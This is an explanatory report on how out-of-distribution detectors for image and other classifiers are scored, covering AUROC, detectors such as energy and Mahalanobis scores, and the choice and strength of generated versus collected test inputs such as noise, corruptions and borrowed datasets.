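# Generated and collected out-of-distribution inputs in the evaluation of neural-network detectors

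## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and how is it scored?

An out-of-distribution detector checks, while a neural network is in use, whether an input is unlike the data the network learned from. Networks tend to do well on inputs that resemble their training data, but it is hard to predict what they will do with anything else. Engineers who put a network into a car or a hospital therefore want a detector (sometimes called a monitor or supervisor) to raise an alarm when an input is too unusual for the network's answer to be trusted. Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the name of the task in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). They also proposed a very simple detector and a way to measure how good it is, and later work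 still uses both.

### A digit classifier and a frog

MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A network can be trained on these images to sort digits into ten classes, 0 to 9. In-distribution (ID) data for this network are images like those in its training set. In practice, researchers use the test images, which come from the same source but were not used in training. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from outside the training distribution. A photograph of a frog is clearly OOD, but researchers disagree about where the boundary lies for harder cases, such as a "7" under a layer of noise.

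The network will label the frog as one of the ten digits. Its last layer produces ten numbers, called logits, one per digit, and has no output for "none of these". The softmax function turns each logit into a probability by taking its exponential and dividing by the sum of all ten exponentials, so the probabilities always add up to 1. The network's answer is the digit with the highest probability. As Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) put it in *Outside the Box*, a classifier "must, by definition, output one of the classes it was trained for".

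The classifier usually gives the frog a high probability for one digit rather than about 10% for each, because the exponential magnifies small differences between logits. Suppose the logit is 4 for "8" and 0 for the other nine digits. The exponential of 4 is about 54.6, so the probability of "8" is 54.6 / (54.6 + 9), or 86%. Real networks are similarly confident. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random Gaussian noise to an MNIST classifier, its average confidence in its chosen digit was 91%. For shrunken black-and-white photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles that includes frogs, it was 87%.

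### Score and threshold

A detector computes a single number from the input and the network's response to it, then compares that number with a threshold. In most papers a high score means the input looks normal, so the detector accepts inputs that score above the threshold and flags those below it as OOD. If the network classifies digits and the OOD inputs are images of frogs, raising the threshold catches more frogs but also flags more genuine digits.

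Developers commonly set the threshold on ID data alone, for instance at the value that lets 95% of ID images through, so they don't need to know in advance what the out-of-distribution inputs will look like. It is harder to find a score that separates the two groups, and there are many candidates. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024), a software tool for tuning and comparing detectors, came with 19 of them. Six are most relevant to this report.

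**Maximum softmax probability**, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, uses the network's confidence in its predicted class as the score. This score can rank inputs usefully even when it is misleading as a probability of being correct. For example, a confidence of 91% on pure noise is far too high, but correctly classified digits tend to get even higher values.

**Energy** uses the logits before softmax squeezes them. For logits f₁ to f_K, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, defined it as

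E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x) / T),

where T is a constant, often 1. The score is −E, so that higher again means more normal. The motivation is that softmax discards the overall size of the logits: add 5 to all ten and the probabilities do not move, while −E rises by 5. Training tends to lower the energy of ID inputs, so the discarded part carries information. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave an ID image a confidence of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99, which is next to no difference. The negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

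**Mahalanobis distance** works on the features, meaning the activations inside the network before the final classification step. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed the average feature vector μ_c of each class c in the training data, together with one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class average,

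M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

where f(x) now stands for the feature vector. The covariance matrix rescales the distance, so that a deviation counts for less in a direction in which training images vary a lot anyway.

**GradNorm** scores an input by the summed size of the gradients for the last layer's weights. These gradients describe how a small change in each weight would change the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution and the softmax output, which measures how far the output is from giving every class the same probability. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, expected the score to be larger for ID inputs. They showed that, up to a constant, it is the product of U, the summed size of the features, and V, a measure of how uneven the softmax output is. The idea that ID inputs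 give larger gradients is more a working hypothesis than a result, and *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024) described the reason for it as still unclear.

**The box monitor** comes from program analysis. Henzinger and colleagues ran the training images through the network, recorded the activations of a layer near the output, grouped them within each class, and drew the smallest box around each group. In a toy case with two neurons, one class gave values from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. A new input that the network assigns to this class passes if its two values fall inside that box. An input with values of 0.03 and 0.50 would trigger a warning because 0.50 is outside the second neuron's range. Enlarging the boxes reduces false warnings but lets more novel inputs pass.

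**The Gaussian monitor**, described by Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues in *Gaussian-Based Runtime Detection of Out-of-distribution Inputs for Neural Networks* (2021), uses the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's activation for each class instead of hard boundaries. At runtime, each neuron whose value is within about two standard deviations of its mean for the predicted class counts as one vote that the input is normal, and the detector flags inputs with too few votes. It treats each neuron separately, so it ignores correlations between them.

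### Detection rate, false alarm rate and AUROC

Two rates describe a detector at a fixed threshold. The detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that it flags. The false alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that it wrongly flags. Take some invented scores for the digit classifier, with maximum softmax probability in percent as the score:

| Inputs | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five MNIST test digits (ID) | 99, 97, 95, 90, 70 |
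| Five photographs (OOD) | 92, 80, 65, 60, 40 |
| Five digits with inverted colours (OOD) | 100, 98, 96, 93, 85 |

The inverted digits are left out for now. With the threshold at 75, the detector flags three of the five photographs (65, 60 and 40) and one of the five digits (70), so its detection rate is 60% and its false alarm rate is 20%. With the threshold at 94, it flags all five photographs but also two digits, so the false alarm rate rises to 40%. Which setting is better depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are, and two detectors tested at different thresholds are hard to compare.

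AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this by using every threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen ID input. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect detection gives 100%. In the example there are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of a digit and a photograph. The digits at 99, 97 and 95 each score higher than all five photographs, which gives 15 correctly ordered pairs. The digit at 90 scores higher than four photographs and the digit at 70 higher than three, so 22 of the 25 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 88%.

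The box monitor cannot be included in such comparisons. It has no single threshold to vary, so Azeem and colleagues could not compute an AUROC for it.

A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a usable alarm, because AUROC doesn't account for how rare OOD inputs are. If 10 inputs in 10,000 are OOD and the false alarm rate is 5%, the operator gets about 500 false alarms for at most 10 real ones. AUROC also covers all thresholds, so it can fall even when performance improves at the threshold in use. Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on SVHN, a dataset of street photographs of house numbers, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images. Switching from softmax to energy cut the share of missed OOD images from 48% to 36%, but AUROC fell slightly, from 91.9% to 91.0%.

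The terms in the original papers can mislead readers. Liu and colleagues treat ID as the "positive" class, so their "false positive rate" is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID, though most people would expect it to measure false alarms. Hashemi and colleagues describe their false alarm rate as a share of all flagged inputs. At the threshold of 75 above, one of the four flagged images is a digit, so the rate is 25% by their wording but 20% as defined here.

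### When AUROC falls below 50%

When the inverted digits replace the photographs, the real digit at 99 scores higher than four of them, the one at 97 scores higher than three, and the remaining real digits score higher than two, one and none. The real digit scores higher in 10 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 40%. Overall, the detector ranks the OOD inputs as *more* normal than the ID inputs. At the threshold of 75, it catches none of the OOD inputs and still raises a false alarm on one real digit. At an AUROC of 0%, it would rank every OOD input as more normal than every ID input.

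Published results include such cases. Lee and colleagues reported 99% for their full Mahalanobis method with CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD. Huang and colleagues applied a Mahalanobis detector to a network with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and it scored 42% on pictures of species from iNaturalist and 41% on scenes from another dataset, SUN. They suspected that fitting Gaussians works less well with so many classes. Azeem and colleagues tested GradNorm on a single MNIST network, where it scored 89% on digits with Gaussian noise and 0% on digits with inverted colours. The product U · V may explain the difference. An MNIST digit is mostly black and its inverted copy is mostly white, and the extra brightness probably makes the features larger, which pushes the score towards "normal".

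Reversing GradNorm's scores would raise its AUROC on inverted digits from 0% to 100%. But the reversed detector would get 11% on noisy digits, and nobody running the system knows beforehand which kind of input it will receive.

Some low AUROCs may come from a sign error in the code that computes the score. The table from Azeem and colleagues includes a detector that uses the largest logit as its score. When one logit dominates, this is nearly the same quantity as negative energy, so the two detectors should roughly agree, but their AUROCs add up to about 100% on every test set, for example 75% and 25% on CIFAR-10 photographs. The Gaussian monitor's 6% on those photographs also looks odd. In another experiment by Azeem and colleagues, it flagged 99% of them while accepting 71% of the ID digits, and any ROC curve through that point has an AUROC of at least 70%. The settings in the two experiments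 may have differed, so this doesn't prove a sign error, but the low values are weak evidence that the methods themselves fail.

### The choice of test inputs

The ID inputs for a test are easy to get because a dataset such as MNIST already includes test images. The OOD inputs could be anything else, such as frogs, letters, X-rays, static, or a digit photographed upside down. No natural distribution covers all of these, so nobody can draw a fair sample. Researchers have to choose the OOD inputs, either by distorting ID images or by borrowing images from another dataset. Huang and colleagues wrote that OOD is often defined by a distribution that "simulates unknowns" met in deployment. According to the *Evaluation* documentation for the Monitizer tool, it is not entirely clear which OOD sets are a reasonable choice.

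The choice of out-of-distribution inputs affects the score even when the network and detector stay the same. Using maximum softmax probability on their MNIST classifier, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 99% against uniform noise, 96% against handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset, 95% against black-and-white CIFAR-10 photographs, 90% against Gaussian noise and 85% against printed letters from the notMNIST dataset. The average of the five is 93%. Replacing the printed letters with a second set of uniform noise would raise it to about 96%.

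## What counts as a generated input, and what as a collected one?

Azeem and colleagues named these two kinds of OOD input in their paper on Monitizer. A *generated* input is made by distorting an ID input, for instance by adding noise to a handwritten "7". A *collected* input, such as a CIFAR-10 frog shown to a digit classifier, comes from another dataset. Monitizer makes generated inputs automatically for any ID dataset, including one a user has just added, but a person has to choose the collected ones. Each kind has three classes.

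### The generated classes

Each pixel of a greyscale image has a brightness x, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a distortion replaces x with a new value x′. Monitizer has seven distortions that need nothing except the image. These are common ways to compute them, where "clip" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1:

| Distortion | Formula or procedure |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | x′ = clip(x + e), with a new e for each pixel from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ |
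| Salt-and-pepper noise | with probability p, set the pixel to 0 or 1 at random |
| Contrast | x′ = clip(m + c(x − m)), where m is the average brightness and c is above 1 |
| Light | x′ = clip(b · x), where b is above 1 |
| Colour inversion | x′ = 1 − x |
| Gaussian blur | replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood |
| Rotation | turn the image by a fixed angle |

If m is 0.5 and c is 2, the contrast formula changes a pixel value of 0.6 to 0.7. A value of 0.8 would become 1.1, so clipping reduces it to 1. Constants such as σ and c set the distortion strength, which has to be high enough to turn an ID input into an OOD one.

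The two kinds of noise form the class *noise*, which represents corrupted sensor signals. The other five distortions form the class *perturbation*, which represents changes in the conditions in which a picture is taken. Colour inversion fits this second class poorly, since no ordinary change of lighting swaps black and white.

The third generated class, *wrong prediction*, contains adversarial images, meaning images altered on purpose to make a network fail. Monitizer makes them with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the network's error. The formula comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

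x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

J is the loss that training minimises, θ is the set of network weights, y is the correct label and ε is the step size. FGSM brightens a pixel by ε if brightening it would raise the loss, and otherwise darkens it by ε. The change can be too small for a person to notice.

FGSM needs a trained network, because the gradient depends on the weights. The same digits therefore produce different FGSM test sets for two networks, while a rotated "7" is the same image for both. The name of the class is also slightly overstated, because a network can still classify some FGSM images correctly. In one of the original experiments, a network misclassified 89.4% of them. Azeem and colleagues included the class because Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, had argued that a monitor should catch the network's errors. They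 acknowledge that detecting adversarial images is also a separate research field with different methods.

### The collected classes

The collected classes differ in how closely the borrowed images resemble the ID data. Monitizer's *Benchmarks* documentation gives these examples for a network trained on MNIST digits:

- **Unseen object:** the type of image is familiar but the network has no class for what it shows. The main example is KMNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of Japanese characters in the same format as MNIST. Fashion-MNIST, which shows items of clothing, is the other.
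- **Unseen environment:** the object is familiar but its surroundings are not. The example is SVHN, the photographs of house numbers.
- **New world:** the images have nothing in common with the ID data. CIFAR-10 photographs and the textures in DTD, the Describable Textures Dataset, both belong here.

Azeem and colleagues explain the idea by comparing pairs of datasets. Pictures of objects share no concept with pictures of textures, so they are a new world for a texture classifier, whereas letters are much closer to digits. These comparisons are made by eye, without measuring similarity. Shirts and boots count as the same type of image as digits, presumably because both datasets consist of small greyscale pictures on a black background. House numbers count as a new world for a network that reads German road signs, even though speed-limit signs also contain digits. However, the developers hand-picked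 the images for that pairing, and when they used road signs as a new world for CIFAR-10, they left out a sign with a picture of a truck because CIFAR-10 has a truck class.

MNIST has five collected sets, CIFAR-10 and the road signs have three each, and CIFAR-100 has two. The documentation lists none for Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST, SVHN or DTD, so anyone who works with those gets only generated inputs unless they add their own collected sets. SVHN, as a collected set for MNIST, is the only unseen environment in the list.

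### Where an image came from and what changed in it

A photo of a house number "7" and a photo of a frog are both collected inputs for the digit classifier, but only the house number belongs to one of the network's ten classes. The house number is an example of covariate shift, and the frog is an example of semantic shift.

Under covariate shift, inputs look different but their correct labels remain valid. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, define it by two conditions:

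P_id(y | x) = P_ood(y | x) and P_id(x) ≠ P_ood(x).

Under covariate shift, the distribution of images x changes, but the rule that links an image to its label y stays the same. Under semantic shift, the input shows something outside the network's set of labels, so any label it assigns is wrong.

Whether an input is generated or collected is a separate matter, and all four combinations exist:

| | Covariate shift: a known label is still correct | Semantic shift: no known label is correct |
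|---|---|---|
| **Generated** | A "7" under light noise | A "7" corrupted until the image shows nothing |
| **Collected** | House numbers shown to a digit classifier; real photographs of rain shown to a network trained on sunny streets | Letters or Japanese characters shown to a digit classifier |

The top right cell is easy to overlook because a distorted image keeps its original label in the data file, however much its pixels change. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) describe sensor failures so severe that an image loses its meaning, such as a completely black frame. The file may still record "7", but no classifier could infer that from the image. Guérin and colleagues raise the same doubt about a photograph of a dog that they brightened until little of the animal was visible.

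Rotation can make a label wrong in another way. A "6" turned upside down becomes a "9", so the label in the file is no longer correct. This isn't semantic shift as defined here, because the correct label is still a known one.

The bottom left cell includes ordinary data such as *EMNIST* (Cohen, Afshar and colleagues, 2017), which converts handwritten digits and letters from an archive of the US standards institute NIST into the MNIST format, so that any MNIST classifier can read them. Zhang and colleagues used EMNIST as a natural covariate shift of MNIST in a study of how to choose which test inputs are worth labelling. A small network called LeNet-5 had an accuracy of 98.68% on the original MNIST test images and 92.76% on a set that was half MNIST and half EMNIST. If it did as well as usual on the MNIST half, it got about 87% of the EMNIST images right (2 × 92.76 − 98.68). The same calculation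 gives about 85% for MNIST-C, a set of artificially corrupted MNIST digits. The collected set and the generated set, both with valid labels, therefore reduced accuracy by roughly the same amount.

This use of EMNIST only makes sense for its digits. Showing the classifier EMNIST letters would test semantic shift instead of covariate shift, except for letters such as "O", which looks like a zero. EMNIST is also not a very independent source, because the MNIST digits come from the same NIST archive, according to *Morpho-MNIST* (2018). It therefore isn't obvious why accuracy falls by about 12 points.

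Some shifts don't fit in the table. Zhang and colleagues also built an MNIST test set in which about 34% of the images were zeros and only 2% were nines. Every image is a normal digit and only the proportions have changed, so a detector that judges one image at a time has no abnormal image to flag.

### Earlier divisions

Ferreira and colleagues sorted OOD data for image classifiers into five categories: novel classes, adversarial inputs, distributional shifts, noise and anomalies. They built 79 test sets based on these categories from CIFAR-10 and a German and a Belgian collection of road signs. For novel classes, they paired datasets, for example using Belgian signs as OOD inputs for a network trained on German ones. They made the noise and distributional shifts by altering ID images, applying some effects, such as snow and fog, at intensities from 1 to 5.

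In this scheme, noise and anomalies both come from faulty sensors. They differ in whether the image is still recognizable, which distinguishes the two generated cells in the table above. Monitizer has no separate class for anomalies, so it counts both a faintly speckled digit and an unreadable one as noise.

Guérin and colleagues found three ideas of OOD in the literature: novelty (which this report calls semantic shift), covariate shift and adversarial attack. An adversarial image usually keeps its correct label, so it counts as covariate shift under the definition above, and Zhang and colleagues classify it that way. Guérin and colleagues classify it separately because the attacker has malicious intent, which matters a lot to a security engineer but can't be determined from the pixels.

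These categories are clearer about labels than the generated/collected split, but in experiments the two distinctions tend to coincide. Guérin and colleagues tested three ID datasets with nine OOD sets each. They borrowed all the novelty sets from other datasets and made all the covariate sets by brightening, blurring or pixelating ID images. If a detector does better on novelty than on covariate shift in such a design, the cause might be the missing labels or the many incidental differences between datasets, and the results can't separate the two explanations. Separating them would take collected covariate sets, such as house numbers, and generated novelty sets, such as unreadable digits.

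### The early papers

Both practices go back at least to the paper that named the task, in which Hendrycks and Gimpel listed two ways to supply OOD examples, "using images from different datasets and realistically distorting inputs". Researchers borrowed datasets partly for convenience. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, earlier work on anomaly detection for deep classifiers often relied on poor or proprietary data, whereas anyone could download the existing image collections.

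For images, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested only on existing datasets and pure noise. They made distorted inputs from speech recordings, mixing clean speech at full volume with real background sounds from airports, streets, trains and similar places at 30% volume. People could still hear the speakers clearly, but the speech recogniser made more than twice as many errors. Maximum softmax probability separated noisy from clean recordings with an AUROC of 98% to 100%, depending on the sound. The AUROC was 85% for Chinese speech taken from another dataset.

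Some of their borrowed data also had valid labels. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and they gave it reviews of consumer products as OOD inputs. A favorable review of a camera is still positive, so the network can classify it correctly. The softmax detector still reached an AUROC of 95%. Zhang and colleagues also pair film and product reviews, but call this natural covariate shift.

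Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced the detector ODIN and followed the same plan for images. With CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as ID data, they took photographs from TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN and added two sets of pure noise. The photographs had to match CIFAR's 32×32 pixels, so for TinyImageNet and LSUN they tried both cropping a small patch and shrinking the whole picture. On one CIFAR-100 network, maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 83.7% with LSUN patches but 70.6% with shrunken LSUN images. Liang and colleagues suggest that a shrunken picture keeps its overall layout and so looks more like a CIFAR image. Collected inputs therefore also go through processing that can affect the result.

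### Cases that don't fit neatly

Strictly speaking, a pure noise image is neither generated nor collected, because it is made without distorting an ID image or borrowing from an existing dataset. Liang and colleagues drew every colour value from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, then clipped it to the range from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to adding Gaussian noise with σ = 1 to a blank grey image. About 31% of the values end up at 0 and 31% at 1. Adding ever stronger noise to an image of a digit also eventually leaves only static, so it seems reasonable to treat pure noise as an extreme generated input with semantic shift.

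Papers use the same name for different kinds of test. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST experiment, "Gaussian noise" means images made entirely of noise, and maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 90%. In the table from Azeem and colleagues, it means digits with noise added, and maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 61%. The networks also differed, but the shared name could mislead readers into thinking that the test was the same.

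Researchers often download distorted images instead of making them. The *Datasets* documentation for PyTorch-OOD, a library of detectors and test data, includes MNIST-C, CIFAR10-C and ImageNet-C. Each consists of altered versions of the original images, so they are generated inputs for a network trained on the matching dataset, even though they look like separate datasets.

Azeem and colleagues mention weather in driving as an example of an unseen environment, which is a class of collected inputs. A photograph of real rain fits that class. Guérin and colleagues cite one study that took rainy and snowy scenes from YouTube and another that added rain in a simulator. Artificial snow on an in-distribution photograph is a generated input, and simulated rain is closer to that than to the YouTube scenes because the tester controls how hard it rains. In all these cases, the correct label normally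 stays the same.

FishyScapes, another dataset in PyTorch-OOD, contains CityScapes street scenes with unknown objects from the web blended in. The background is an edited ID image, and the object is collected. The dataset has three versions with different degrees of blending, so researchers can check whether a detector responds only to the edges of the pasted object.

A tester can also leave some classes out of training and use them as OOD inputs. Liang and colleagues did this with 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. These images are undistorted and come from the ID dataset, so they count as neither generated nor collected. They are useful because the network has no label for them, but a detector can't identify them by camera, image size or processing. Hendrycks and Gimpel ran a similar test on text, training on 15 newsgroups and leaving out five, and the AUROC was only 75%.

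**Images from generative models.** A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to turn random numbers into pictures that resemble its training images, and a diffusion model learns to turn noise into pictures in many small steps. Either model may have learned from ID data, but its output isn't a distorted copy of any particular photograph. These pictures are "generated" in the everyday sense, but their labels are less predictable than a noisy digit's, so someone has to look at each picture to know whether it shows a cat, another known class or nothing recognisable.

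### Outliers for training a detector

Researchers use many synthetic OOD images only to train the detector. Hendrycks and Gimpel blurred or rotated MNIST training digits, or added noise to them, and trained an added part of the network, the "abnormality module", to tell them from clean ones. They then tested it on characters and photographs from other datasets and on pure noise. Averaged over five test sets, the AUROC was 93% with maximum softmax probability and 100%, after rounding, with the module. None of the five sets contained distorted digits, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the detector recognises the kind of generated input it was trained on.

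Recent methods use generative models for the same purpose. PyTorch-OOD includes 50,000 images that a GAN trained on CIFAR-100 produced from low-probability settings, and recommends them as extra outliers for training. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the features of training images and keeps those that need the fewest small steps to change the predicted class. It pushes these features across the boundary between the classes, continues for a few more steps, and uses a diffusion model to turn the results into pictures. The procedure doesn't prevent a feature pushed from "cat" to "dog" from becoming a picture of a dog, in which case the supposed outlier has a valid label.

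The method still improved detection on the benchmarks. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, Liao and colleagues report an average AUROC of 97.4%, compared with 90.2% for DreamOOD, an earlier method that also used a diffusion model. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the gain was much smaller, from 92.0% to 92.4%. All the test sets were collected, including images of house numbers, textures and places.

Before ODIN scores an input, it shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the network's confidence, roughly the reverse of an FGSM attack. It does this to ID and OOD inputs alike, so the shift is part of the detector, and a collected photograph still counts as collected. Liang and colleagues chose the size of the shift using 1,000 images held out from each OOD dataset and tested on the rest. The detector was therefore tuned on the same kind of OOD image it was tested on, though they report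 that the choice of tuning set seemed to make little difference.

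## How strong must a distortion be?

A distortion has to be strong enough to turn an ID input into an OOD one. Azeem and colleagues set this condition but give no way to check it, and in the same passage they describe generated inputs as the result of "slightly distorting" ID data. A tester therefore needs a criterion for choosing the noise level. Without one, a low detection rate is hard to interpret, because a faintly speckled "7" may still be ID, in which case the detector is right to accept it.

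### The brightness series

Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs by increasing factors and ran them through a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image classifier. The last row of this table depends on the formula for light given earlier.

| Brightness factor | 1 (original) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.7% | 80.4% | 55.2% | 37.9% |
| Pixel values that end up at full brightness | 1 | 0.5 and above | 0.33 and above | 0.25 and above |

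As the distortion factor increases, accuracy falls by 13 points, then 25, then 17. There is no factor below which the network works and above which it fails. The drop is largest between factors 2 and 3, but four measurements are too few to tell whether the curve bends there, and a bend wouldn't prove that the images at lower factors are ID. Guérin and colleagues ask whether images at factor 2 should count as OOD when the network still classifies more than 80% of them correctly, and they conclude that there is no simple answer. They chose factor 3 for their own experiments, where this ResNet-34 still classifies more than half of the supposedly OOD images correctly.

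The same difficulty arises with adversarial images. If someone changes a few random pixels and the network makes a few more mistakes, it isn't clear whether that counts as an attack.

The convex hull of the training images, which contains every weighted average of them, doesn't provide a usable boundary between ID and OOD either. Guérin and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that new points almost never fall inside the hull in spaces with as many dimensions as images have. If everything outside the hull counted as OOD, every test set would be OOD, even without distortion, and only the training images themselves would certainly be ID.

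### A drop in accuracy

The least ambiguous definition that Guérin and colleagues offer counts a set of images as OOD if the network's accuracy on it falls below a threshold the user chooses. With a threshold of 90%, the brightened photographs are OOD from factor 2 upward. With 80%, the set at factor 2 is ID by 0.4 points and the set at factor 3 is OOD. With 50%, only the set at factor 4 is OOD. The definition is easy to apply to generated inputs because each distorted copy keeps the label of its original, so the tester can compute the accuracy without labelling anything.

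The user must still choose the threshold, and the definition applies only to sets. In the example images that Guérin and colleagues print, the network still recognises a cat at factor 4 but misclassifies a frog at its original brightness. If a tester combines equal numbers of original photographs and photographs at factor 4, the accuracy on the mixture is (93.7 + 37.9) / 2 = 65.8%. With a threshold of 60%, the whole set therefore counts as ID, even though the factor-4 half would be OOD on its own.

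Whether a set counts as OOD also depends on the network. If engineers retrain a classifier on brightened photographs, the same set at factor 3 may become ID. With an accuracy threshold of 80%, a classifier that reaches only 75% on clean images would have its own clean test data labelled OOD. Testers can avoid this second problem by measuring the drop from clean accuracy, for example by calling a set OOD once accuracy falls by ten percentage points.

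I think most testers who want to know whether a distortion matters will end up with some version of this criterion.

 It ties strength to something a user cares about, which a noise setting alone doesn't.

### What people can still recognise

If human judgement is the criterion, a distorted photograph stays in-distribution as long as a person can still name what it shows. This criterion applies to single images and doesn't depend on a network.

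However, people and networks don't fail on the same inputs. Small FGSM changes and the background noise in Hendrycks and Gimpel's speech experiment both caused many network errors without confusing people. By the human criterion, all of these inputs are ID and a detector is right to accept them, but an engineer who wants warnings about unreliable answers would want the detector to reject them.

Guérin and colleagues raise a similar objection to a 2022 benchmark for ImageNet, which kept only the candidate images that two human labelers both called OOD. Images that are hard for people are not necessarily hard for the network. Even if they are, they may be too easy for the detector, because the procedure drops the less clear cases.

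Dropping unclear cases can make a large difference to a detector's measured performance. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector for degraded images on driving scenes, with clear weather as ID and bad weather as OOD. The researchers removed rainy scenes by hand if the only sign of rain was a wet road. They judged by eye which snow was heavy enough for the main benchmark, and reported light snow and light rain separately because the boundary was too ambiguous. On one dataset, the AUROC was 85% for heavy snow and 51% for light snow, which is close to chance. Training the detector with artificial weather raised these figures to 95% and 81%.

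### Where the label is lost

Distortion strength also has an upper limit, beyond which a generated input loses its label and the covariate shift becomes a semantic shift. Few people would object to a detector flagging such an image, but the image no longer tests how the detector handles a recognisable object in poor conditions.

The limit differs from image to image, so one setting can leave some photographs readable and erase others. A brightness factor of 4 turns neighbouring pixels of 0.1 and 0.2 in a dark photograph into 0.4 and 0.8, which increases the contrast between them. In a bright photograph, pixels of 0.5 and 0.7 both reach the maximum of 1, and the difference between them disappears.

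Let s be the share of images at factor 4 that still match their label. The network's accuracy gives a rough lower bound on s. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so a network that can only guess gets about 10% right. If the network classified every image that still matches its label correctly and guessed on the rest, its accuracy would be s + 0.1(1 − s). Setting this equal to 0.379 gives s = 0.31. At least about 31% of the images must therefore still be recognisable in principle, and the true share is probably higher, because the network is unlikely to be perfect on them. The calculation gives no upper bound on s, so a tester can't use it to work out how many labels are already wrong.

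### Five levels of severity

Testers who download ImageNet-C or CIFAR-10-C get distortions at preset strengths. Both collections go back to work by Hendrycks and Dietterich in 2019. CIFAR-10-C applies 15 types of corruption at five severity levels each, as Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, describe it. Level 1 is the mildest. The documentation of PyTorch-OOD sorts the corruptions into groups:

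- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur
- **Weather:** frost, snow, fog and brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic transform, pixelation and JPEG compression
- **Extra:** speckle noise, spatter, Gaussian blur and saturation

The first four groups contain the 15 main types.

A severity level is a position in a list of settings, and each corruption has its own list. In Alibi Detect's *alibi_detect.utils.perturbation* module, a set of Python functions for distorting images, defocus blur takes a radius, zoom takes a zoom factor, and elastic transform takes a standard deviation and a multiplier. These settings share no unit, so "level 3" can't mean the same amount of damage for defocus blur as for zoom.

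Becker and colleagues provide measurements. They work with networks that locate objects in photographs, and use COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, as ID data. Their detector adds a small extra branch to such a network. During training, the branch learns to give similar feature vectors to different photographs with the same distortion, and different vectors to photographs with different distortions. The researchers then average the vectors of clean training images into a reference vector μ. The score of a new image with vector z is 1 − zᵀμ, which grows as the image moves away from the clean average. They tested it on the ImageNet-C corruptions and on a second collection of distortions from research on image quality, also with five levels. These are some of the AUROCs:

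| Distortion | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (ImageNet-C type) | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Brightness (ImageNet-C type) | 54.7% | 89.5% | 98.6% |
| Spatter (ImageNet-C type) | 55.0% | 87.0% | 99.9% |
| Elastic transform (ImageNet-C type) | 92.7% | 90.8% | 89.0% |
| Gaussian blur (ImageNet-C type) | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Gaussian blur (image-quality type) | 48.2% | 85.2% | 99.9% |
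| Darkening (image-quality type) | 48.9% | 50.0% | 98.1% |

At level 1, Gaussian noise is almost perfectly detectable, but brightness is barely detectable. Gaussian blur at level 1 gives 99.8% in one collection and 48.2% in the other, so a distortion's name and level together don't determine its strength. Elastic transform becomes slightly harder to detect at higher levels.

These figures measure how visible a distortion is to one detector, which isn't the same as how much it harms the network. Becker and colleagues measured harm through mean average precision (mAP), the usual score for locating objects, and computed the relative loss

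ΔmAP = 100 · (mAP_clean − mAP_distorted) / mAP_clean.

A fall from 50 to 40 would be a 20% loss. Losses also differed between corruptions at the same level, and the ImageNet-C types generally caused larger losses than the image-quality types.

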